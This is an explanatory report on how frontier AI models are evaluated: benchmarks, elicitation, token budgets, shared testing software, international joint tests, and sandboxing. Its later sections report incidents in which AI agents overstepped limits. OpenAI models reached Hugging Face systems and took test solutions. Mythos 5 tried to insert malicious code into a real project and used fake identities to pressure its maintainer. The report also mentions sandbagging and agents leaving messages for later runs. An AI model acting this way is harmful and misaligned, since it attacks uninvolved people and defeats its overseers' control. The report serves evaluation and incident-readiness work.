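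Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* later reported a score of 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable had access to tools, so some of the rise since early 2025 may come from the tools rather than the model.

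At 74%, the exam can still separate weaker models from stronger ones, but faulty questions matter more. Suppose 5% of the answers in the key were wrong. This would hardly have mattered when the best model scored 8%. At 74%, the faulty questions could account for about a fifth of the marks the model loses, and a perfect model would score only about 95%.

The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis describes its methods in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which lists HLE-Diamond among the nine evaluations in the firm's current index and the original exam among fourteen legacy evaluations. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in October 2026, according to the firm's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*.

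A score of 68% on HLE-Diamond is not directly comparable with earlier scores on the original. Bean and colleagues recommend that anyone who revises a benchmark should report results on both versions, which would show how much of a change in scores comes from the questions. Today, HLE-Diamond is the better test for comparing leading models on academic questions, while the original is still useful for tracking progress since 2025.

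### Best-case ability and consistency

Harder questions are not the only answer to saturation. Testers can also ask whether a model gets easy questions right every time.

The same model can look almost perfect or poor depending on how repeated attempts are scored. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 70% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of four attempts is correct, which researchers call pass@4, is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99%. The chance that all four are correct, which they call pass^4, is 0.7⁴, or 24%.

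*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to simple tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in groups of four closely related variations. The researchers, who work at Google, tested 18 models for consistency over repeated attempts at the same prompt and across the variations in each group.

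The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently, their average score fell to 85.8%. They scored 100% on the equivalent best-case measure, so they could do the tasks but didn't always do them. Among all 18 models, the gap between the best-case and consistency scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Of the remaining errors, 73% involved visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in the models' perception.

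A competitor's model scored highest on Google's benchmark, with 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). This is some reassurance that the benchmark does not favour Google's own models, though the choice of questions still affects the results. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted failures that people would find shocking. The results therefore show that leading models still make elementary mistakes, but not how often they make them in ordinary use.

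For the agency worried about cyber attacks, a model's best result matters more, as with Kimi K3's single successful break-in. A hospital that wants a model to copy drug doses from charts needs consistency. Princeton University researchers make a similar distinction between AI that assists a person and AI that works alone. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough if someone checks its work, but not if nobody does.

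Models may become more capable without becoming much more consistent. The Princeton University team tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily from models released in early 2024 to those released in late 2025, but an overall measure of reliability improved only slightly. The researchers therefore asked NIST to treat reliability as a standard objective alongside capability. They say their findings are preliminary and come from a limited set of benchmarks.

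### The pull towards what is easy to score

Automatic grading makes large evaluations affordable, but the Network warns that it favours measuring things that a machine can score easily, even when they are only stand-ins for what the testers care about. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, where an answer is marked correct only if it is identical to the one in the answer key.

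Questions in Humanity's Last Exam needed short answers that a grader could check, so the organisers banned open-ended ones. Phan and colleagues accept that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions of this kind, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research independently. Research also involves choosing a worthwhile question and noticing when an experiment has gone wrong, and neither of these important tasks has a short answer to look up.

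The Network recommends keeping automatic grading, but says testers should first consider whether it would distort what they are trying to measure. If they use it, they should compare the automatic grades with human ones on a representative sample. They can then use the automated test as a screen, with people reviewing some of the results. These checks would catch a grader that marks answers wrongly, but not a benchmark that leaves out the important parts of a job, because the human graders would be marking the same narrow tasks.

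Testers need different tasks to cover those parts. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) proposes a draft four-stage method for organisations that want to know how AI would affect their own work. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". An organisation starts with its own goals and chooses a set of "events", somewhat like a decathlon, that produce data on the concepts it cares about. The hospital could combine a benchmark on reading charts with a trial on a ward. This should improve external validity, but two hospitals with different events could not easily compare their results. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

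Open-world evaluations go further by giving a model an open-ended task in a realistic setting. People then study what it does instead of relying on a fixed answer key. The Network calls this an emerging field and refers readers to a 2026 paper by Kapoor and colleagues. Such tests can reveal abilities and mistakes that nobody thought to write a question about, but they are slow and hard to repeat exactly. They are therefore better suited to studying a few important questions than to comparing twenty models.

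Realistic test environments can also be dangerous. PYMNTS mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident led to calls for test environments that are more realistic and also give models fewer chances to manipulate the test. These aims can conflict, because connecting a test to the live internet makes it more realistic but also lets the model affect people outside the test.

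## Drawing out what a model is able to do

A model may fail a benchmark item because it lacks the ability, or because the instructions were unclear, a tool was broken, a safeguard made it refuse, or it ran out of tokens. The score alone doesn't show the reason. Testers use elicitation to remove the causes of failure unrelated to ability.

The quality of the test setup matters most when testers conclude that a model is not dangerous. If a poor setup lowers a model's score on a coding benchmark by ten points, a buyer may choose a slightly worse product. But if an institute wrongly concludes from a poor setup that a model can't carry out a cyber attack, the developer may release it with weak safeguards, and attackers will then have months to find a better setup. Testers need only one working setup to show that a model is dangerous, but to show that it isn't, they have to argue that no setup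 within an attacker's reach would work.

Elicitation can improve models about as much as training them with five to twenty times the computing power, according to research cited in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025).

### From the prompt to the hosting service

AISI wrote its protocol as a checklist for its own teams. Researchers first establish a baseline and run a small pilot study, then change the setup and see what difference it makes. They also write up changes that didn't help, so colleagues don't repeat them.

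The prompt is usually the easiest thing to change. Testers can make the instructions less ambiguous, match the format the model expects, or encourage the model to break the task into parts. They can do this by hand or have another language model rewrite the prompt.

Evaluators then give the model tools and a scaffold. A model may need a command line, a way to run Python code, or internet access. The scaffold can also make it check and revise its work, or have several copies of the model criticise each other. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared a simple scaffold with the best ones outsiders had built for SWE-bench, the software benchmark. In late 2024 the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap later narrowed, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important, the benchmark was close to saturation, or scaffold builders had not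 yet caught up with the newest models.

Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before answering. More reasoning generally raises scores and costs more, and the Network notes that the effect can be especially strong in advanced mathematics.

Scores also depend on the number of attempts and how testers divide the budget between them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens, counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short attempts raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the score rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, probably because each problem takes a long stretch of work.

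Refusals make a model's score uncertain. If a model refuses 40 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 45 of the other 60, it could be capable of solving anywhere from 45 to 85 of them. AISI and CAISI therefore test capabilities with the developers' filters switched off. This carries risks. Mythos 5 pursued its supply-chain attack during an AISI cyber test with the filters off and internet access on.

Testers need to check the service that hosts the model. Several companies may offer the same open-weight model, or the testers may run it themselves. A host may store the parameters at lower precision to save memory (quantisation), limit how much text the model can take in, or use the wrong template for presenting messages to the model. The Network warns that overall results may not reveal such faults, and that the risk is particularly high when testers host a model themselves.

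The Network's remedy is to run two to five exploratory items, check that the results are broadly in line with published scores, and investigate any large difference. That is enough to reveal a badly broken model, but a loss of ten points would go unnoticed because even with five items, each one counts for 20 points. It is safer to rerun a whole public benchmark, as CAISI did when it reproduced two of Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.2.

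### Keeping some items back

Testers who try many setups and report the highest score can also make a model look better than it is, because that score is partly due to luck.

Suppose a tester tries twenty prompts on the same 100 items, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in one score, is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the twenty scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy. The top-scoring prompt would therefore score about 78.6% on average, even though it is no better than the others.

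The real bias is smaller because the prompts share the same items. Suppose every prompt gets the same 60 easy items right and the same 20 hard ones wrong, so luck affects only the remaining 20. If each prompt has a 50% chance of getting each of those right, its true accuracy is still 70%, but the standard error falls to about 2.2 points and the best of the twenty prompts scores only about 4 points too high.

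The Network calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the items into three sets that don't overlap:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 items | Trying things by hand and reading what the model does |
| Tuning | 70–80% of the items | Choosing the prompt, tools and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of the items | Producing the reported score, once tuning is finished |

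On a fresh evaluation set, the winning prompt in the example would score 70% on average. The score would be less precise, though, because leaving only 25 of the 100 items for evaluation doubles the standard error to 9.2 points. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items usually matters more. A tester with 100 items and only a few prompts to compare could reasonably keep 70 for evaluation, which would reduce the standard error to 5.5 points.

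Testers sometimes discover a fault only during the final run. METR (2024) distinguishes between spurious failures and real bottlenecks. A broken link in the test environment is a spurious failure, so testers can fix it and run the item again. A model that keeps losing track of its plan has a real bottleneck. Testers should try hard to overcome this on the tuning items, but if it still happens in the final run, the failure counts, because fixing it then would amount to tuning on the evaluation set.

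### How far scores rise with a larger budget

Until late 2025, giving a model more tokens rarely changed its results on cyber tasks, because models got stuck or lost track of what they had done. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes an experiment with the security firm Irregular that found this had changed. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed a model's earlier work so the model could continue after filling its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

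The recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The sample was too small to estimate success rates precisely, but large enough to show that they rose with the budget.

Success rates in AISI's tests rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled, so each further point took more tokens than the last. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, the model would need about 650 million tokens to reach 50%.

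A run with AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (2026), by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, describes a full evaluation with five runs on each of 107 tasks, at up to 50 million tokens per run. At $10 a run, that evaluation would cost a little over $5,000 per model, which is not much for a government deciding whether a model is dangerous.

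McFadyen and colleagues, a team led by AISI researchers, tested whether larger budgets also help outside cybersecurity. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model used the same simple scaffold and had ten attempts at each task. The table shows the average gain when the budget rose from the top of its usual range to the study's limit.

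| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

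The two large gains call for some caution. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to fewer than two problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, models could keep submitting new answers, and McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of them was right. In half of the attempts, the model was also told whether each answer was correct. The average gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Such feedback is realistic for an attacker, who can often see whether an exploit has worked, but much less so for someone who can't check the answer to their question.

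The budget still matters on the software benchmarks, even though the gains there are small. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that performance on the two benchmarks rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Testers who already allow 7 or 16 million tokens get most of that gain, but those who allow only 1 million miss it.

AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. A cap of 2.5 million tokens is therefore ample for a ten-minute task but may end a ten-hour one long before the agent could finish. No model completed The Last Ones, the 20-hour simulated break-in that Kimi K3 also attempted, with a cap below 30 million tokens.

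The token budget has a large effect on estimates of the longest task a model can handle. AISI measured cyber tasks by how long they take a human, and estimated the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The higher figure is less certain because it may exceed the length of any task AISI tested. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the longest was 12 hours, though AISI may have added longer ones since.

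### What it takes to say that a model "cannot" do something

If a model's success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on its ability. A failure under those conditions doesn't show that the model can't do the task.

A flat curve is better evidence, although it may show only the limit of one setup. HealthBench scores hardly rose with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues say the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, the scaffold may have been unsuitable, or the grader may have been unable to recognise further improvement. Time limits and caps on the number of turns can also flatten a curve.

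The evidence can also go out of date quickly. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested seven models released up to February 2026 on The Last Ones and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose with the budget, and the study found no plateau. A few months later, AISI, which had already tested an earlier version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, reported that a newer version had completed the industrial attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. Anyone who claims that a model can't do something should therefore state the exact version as well as the budget.

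Suppose the agency testing whether a model can copy a protected database from a company network makes ten attempts with 50 million tokens each, and all of them fail. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt would fail all ten about 11% of the time, so the agency can't rule out an ability that would matter to an attacker. It should read the transcripts to see how far the model got and whether it was still making progress when the token budget ran out. If it was, the agency should raise the budget before drawing a conclusion. The agency also has to consider whether the model was deliberately underperforming, which a larger budget would not necessarily reveal.

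Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. But new models also solve tasks that earlier ones couldn't, and these are hard to predict from limited data or from older models. Failure in short runs is therefore weak evidence that a model can't complete a long attack.

Testers can't try every setup, so their conclusions have to specify the kind of attacker they apply to. AISI matches its elicitation to the skills, knowledge and computing power that different attackers would have. An amateur may use a model with little modification, while a well-funded group could build a custom scaffold and pay for thousands of attempts. A model that is of little use to the amateur might therefore still be useful to the group.

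The cost of human labour helps evaluators decide which budgets are realistic. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) points out that AI costs may rise because models are completing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or because models are spending more on computing power relative to the human cost of the same task. An attack that would take an expert 20 hours is cheap at $60, so a test that stops at $5 doesn't represent what even a modestly funded attacker would do.

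Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost tends to fall as the budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible one for estimating what an attack would cost. It is less suitable for finding the limit of a model's ability, because an attacker with one valuable target may pay far more for a rare success.

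AISI acknowledged in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it may underestimate how capable models are. It often could not fine-tune them, did not use the largest possible budgets, and did not always build a custom scaffold.

### The same setup or the best setup

Testers can give every model the same setup or give each model the setup that suits it best. The Network says that scoring should always use the same criteria and graders for every model. How strictly to standardise the prompts and settings depends on the question the test is meant to answer.

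| Question | Suitable setup |
|---|---|
| Has a new model improved on the previous one? | The same for both, over a wide range of budgets |
| Does a particular prompt work better with one model than another? | The same prompt and settings for both |
| Which model should an organisation buy? | The prompts, tools and budget it would use in practice |
| Could an attacker use this model to cause serious harm? | The best that such an attacker could plausibly build |

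An identical setup is not always fair. The prompt and scaffold may suit one developer's models better than another's, and the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts. The token budget can also affect the result. ITPro reports that AISI limited its cyber tests to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable, and that without the cap the models succeeded too often for it to calculate how long a task they could handle. But when AISI used 50 million tokens to estimate progress among the past year's models, the trend was about 60% steeper. Newer models gain more from a large budget, so a low cap understates their lead.

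Giving each model its best setup avoids some of these problems, but then the comparison depends on how hard the testers worked on each model. A tester who tries twenty prompts on one model and only one on another could give the first a lead of up to 8.6 points through luck alone. Scoring the chosen prompt on separate items removes that error, but the first model may still benefit from a better prompt, and the second might have gained as much from the same effort. Testers should therefore spend similar effort on each model and report what they tried.

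Reporting results over a range of budgets reduces the conflict. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range. Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (2026) that developers' safety frameworks should also account for realistic use with large amounts of computing power. However, METR (2026) considers it fine to report a benchmark score alone if extra spending hardly changes it and the budget was reasonable.

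If an institute has time for only one test setup before release, the choice depends on the decision the results will inform. For deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards, the setup that draws out the most ability is better, because a standard one could miss a dangerous ability. The institute can run the standard comparison after release, when it has more time.

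## Running tests with shared software and repeating them at another institute

Once testers have chosen a setup, they have to run it on every item, often several times, and keep a record that others can check. Many use shared software for this instead of writing their own. Sharing software removes some, but not all, of the reasons two testers get different scores for the same model.

### How Inspect runs an item

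UK AISI released Inspect as open-source software in April 2024, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*, and now develops it with Meridian Labs. The documentation, UK AISI's *Inspect*, lists more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

An Inspect evaluation has three main parts. The dataset holds the items and the correct answers, the solver gets an answer from the model, and the scorer grades it. In a quiz on capital cities, the solver can be a single request to the model, and the scorer can compare the reply with the answer key. Harder tests use an agent as the solver.

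Suppose the item is a beginner's capture-the-flag task, a security puzzle where the model must find a hidden string of text called the flag. The dataset contains the instructions, an encoded file and the correct flag. Inspect first sets up a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and copies the file into it. The agent software then sends the model the instructions and a list of tools it can use, such as a command line and a way to run Python.

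The model can't run commands itself, so it writes a request to list the files, and Inspect runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output. The model then writes a second request to decode the file and, after receiving the result, submits what looks like the flag. The scorer compares this with the flag in the dataset and marks the item right or wrong. If the model never submits anything, the run ends when it reaches its limit on tokens, time or turns, and the item counts as a failure.

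The log contains every message, tool call and output, along with the settings and the score. Testers can open it in a browser and may find, for example, that a file the task needed was missing from the sandbox, so the model could not have succeeded.

Because these parts are separate, testers can change one and keep the others. They can run the same item on another model, remove a tool, or replace the exact comparison with a language model that grades answers against written criteria.

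Singapore's Moonshot does a similar job. It is unrelated to Moonshot AI, the company that makes Kimi K3. The research group EleutherAI maintains an evaluation harness that VIPS, an engineering school, recommends as the alternative to Inspect for academic benchmarks. Stanford University's HELM runs many models on the same tasks and reports several measures for each, such as accuracy and bias. It is designed more for comparing models publicly than for testing agents in a sandbox. UK AISI and CAISI use Inspect, while Singapore has used Moonshot for the Network's joint exercises.

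### What the software settles and what it leaves open

Shared software handles routine problems that can distort a score. Suppose a model would answer 80% of 500 questions correctly, but the service hosting it fails on 20 of them. A home-made script might count those 20 as wrong answers and report a score of about 76.8%. Inspect has commands to retry failed evaluations and to run whole sets of tasks with retries, so testers can recover the missing answers.

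Two institutes can run the same benchmark in Inspect but choose different prompts, token budgets, graders and companies to host the model. A model's answers can also differ when the settings are identical. Testers often set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that answers can still vary, partly because of how a host groups requests from different users.

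Anyone who wants to reproduce a score therefore needs a detailed record. The table is based mainly on the Network's guide.

| What to record | Why another tester needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, host and known hosting details | Hosts may run the same model at lower precision or with less room for text |
| Benchmark version and the exact version of the code | A small correction to either can change the score |
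| Prompts, worked examples, tools and scaffold | These affect how much of its ability a model shows |
| Temperature, reasoning effort, and limits on tokens, time and turns | A low limit can cut off an answer before the model finishes it |
| Safeguards on or off, and any attempts to get round them | A refusal may look like a lack of ability |
| The grader, its instructions and its own log | Two graders may mark the same answer differently |
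| Number of attempts and how the testers combined them | The best of ten attempts is a different measure from the average |
| Full logs, each labelled as a debugging, tuning or final run | Others can check the grading and see which runs produced the score |

Institutes can't always publish all of this, because full logs contain the test questions and may contain dangerous answers. They can still share the logs privately, which is how the Network found out why its members' first scores differed.

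### The Network's joint exercises

The first exercise took place in October and November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the Network was then called, had the American, British and Singaporean institutes test Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B using both Inspect and Moonshot. Two of the benchmarks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text.

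| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before correction | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| GSM8K, after correction | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD2.0 (F1, a combined measure of precision and recall) | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

The institutes knew that the best models already did very well on GSM8K and chose it to study the testing process. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their scores differed by up to 6.5 points. After sharing their code and logs, they found that their programs extracted the final answer in different ways and that they had set different limits on the length of the model's replies. After they corrected these differences, the error rate in Singapore's test fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of the apparent mistakes had come from the test setup. Britain's score remained about 1.5 points lower. Singapore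 and the US had used the same eight examples, and Britain may have used different ones, which could explain the gap.

The institutes deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD2.0. The US institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the British and Singaporean institutes gave basic ones. Singapore also included four worked examples. The US score was 9.4 points higher than the British one, even though the British institute had reported an uncertainty of only 0.4 points. That uncertainty covered chance variation within one setup, but not how much the score would change with a different setup.

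The US institute also tested the model in fourteen languages using a third benchmark, MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. The institutes suggested recruiting native speakers for future tests and agreeing, before testing begins, on the method and how to report negative results.

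The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and Britain as the leaders, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages. A language model graded the answers, and people checked its grades. The participants later worried that seeing the automatic grades might have influenced the people checking them, so in the next exercise they kept the automatic and human grades on separate sheets.

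**The third exercise**, published in July 2025, tested agents and involved the same nine members. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Singapore led the first, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and ran the tests in Moonshot. Two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but either had malicious instructions hidden in a file or were easy to carry out unsafely.

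Human graders passed the larger, closed model on about 46% of the tasks and the smaller, open-weight model on about 23%. These figures probably understate how safe the agents were, because on some harmless tasks the graders also failed agents for being unable to use their tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out the work on about 30% of the harmless tasks.

The differences between languages are hard to interpret because each institute graded only one to three languages, so they may partly reflect differences between graders. Some graders forced a pass or fail on unclear cases, while others marked them as impossible to assess. Graders also disagreed about what was safe, such as whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Translation also introduced errors. For example, a tool could fail if the translators changed a person's name in the task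 but not in the tool.

Two language models also graded the agents' work. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than the human graders, but both were stricter in Mandarin.

France and South Korea also varied the tests. France used a different model and simplified the automatic grader's instructions. These had asked the grader to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. South Korea tried eleven temperature settings between 0 and 1, with five runs at each, and found no significant effect on safety.

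Britain led the second part, on cybersecurity. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, and InterCode, which has 79 easier ones. They started from the same baseline of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens and a temperature of 0.7. Each institute then changed one setting at a time.

Most changes had little effect. Raising the temperature lowered one model's success rate, but changing the prompt or removing a single tool made no significant difference. In the first exercise, by contrast, the setup with the most carefully written prompt scored highest by a wide margin. One possible reason is that an agent can try again after a poor start, unlike a model that answers only once. The prompt changes were also modest, such as asking the agent to reason step by step.

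One model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling its token limit to 5 million hardly raised its success rate. Models released since late 2025 make good use of higher limits, so this result doesn't justify a low limit today.

The exercise also showed that a single attempt can be unreliable. One model solved some InterCode tasks inconsistently, succeeding on some attempts and failing on others for 45 of the 79 tasks. Two institutes with identical setups could easily report different scores if they ran each task only once. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

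The Network has since focused more on written guidance. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The guide for outside testers followed in July.

### The joint British and American test of Kimi K3

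British and American testers have also evaluated models together to learn about the models themselves. They tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and Kimi K3 in July 2026.

UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. On the 41 browser-attack tasks in ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, while the leading models achieved it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In the 32-step simulated break-in, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

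The institutes could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than those for the other models. They also published a single set of results, so the evaluation, unlike the 2024 exercise, doesn't show whether each institute would have reached the same scores separately.

### Isolating the test environment

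An agent that can run code could damage the tester's computers, by accident or otherwise, so testers confine it to a sandbox. UK AISI designed Inspect to work with several kinds of sandbox. Containers, which Docker and Kubernetes manage, start quickly but share the core of the host computer's operating system. Virtual machines, which Proxmox can provide, each run their own operating system, so they isolate the agent more fully but use more computing power.

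A sandbox with open internet access may protect the tester but not the rest of the world. Testers have still allowed it, because real attackers can download tools and look things up, and an agent that can't may appear less capable than it is. A compromise is to put copies of the necessary tools in the sandbox and block internet access. This also makes a test easier to repeat, since websites change and some contain the answers.

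Isolation can also fail to keep information in or out. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

### The incidents of July 2026

On 16 July, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company didn't know whose agent it was and had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards reduced.

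The test environment didn't give the models direct internet access, but they reached Hugging Face's production database and took the test's solutions. They also got into four accounts on four other services. Fortune (2026) confirmed that Modal Labs was one of the companies affected. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its systems, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

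OpenAI shut down the prototype and tightened its controls, accepting that this would slow research. It also asked METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour independently.

UK AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July, after its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The institute had run a capture-the-flag task on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of the runs. All of them targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

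In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, and its investigation found no resulting harm.

UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, so the models hadn't escaped from their sandbox. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people, and it had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour during a run. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. That mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, which also appeared in runs with correct instructions.

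Mythos 5 acted outside the rules in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). These rates are weak evidence of how often the models would do this elsewhere. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used.

UK AISI then recreated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

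Models from other developers behaved similarly in the simulations, though to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that it thinks nothing in the scenario is real. A simulation can't show exactly what Mythos 5 would do to real people, but the July test had already shown it was willing to act against them under at least some conditions.

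Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the model's behaviour severe. By then, the company had found four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cyber tests, all built by an outside partner. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected.

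The first search for such cases covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one from January 2026. Complete logs made it possible for Anthropic to find that case, but it did not do so until August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

UK AISI has since stopped giving agents internet access by default in its cyber tests, and staff now have to justify granting it. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved within the rules, and monitoring that can block an action during a run.

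### Preparing for the next incident

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It covers cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. Those limits can be implicit, so the British incident would count even though the sandbox held. The agencies also want organisations to learn from near-misses.

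| Stage | Recommended practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Put technical controls in place; get staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; test the monitoring and protect it from interference |
| Respond | Collect and keep evidence; stop the activity |
| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before restarting any agents |
| Report | Contact those affected; notify the government; share information publicly |

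The technical controls start with giving an agent only the access it needs and telling it clearly what is out of bounds. Testers should use each environment only once where they can, and restrict agents to the intended communication channels. They should limit internet access to approved sites where possible, and send all traffic through a monitored gateway. They also need a quick way to shut an agent down.

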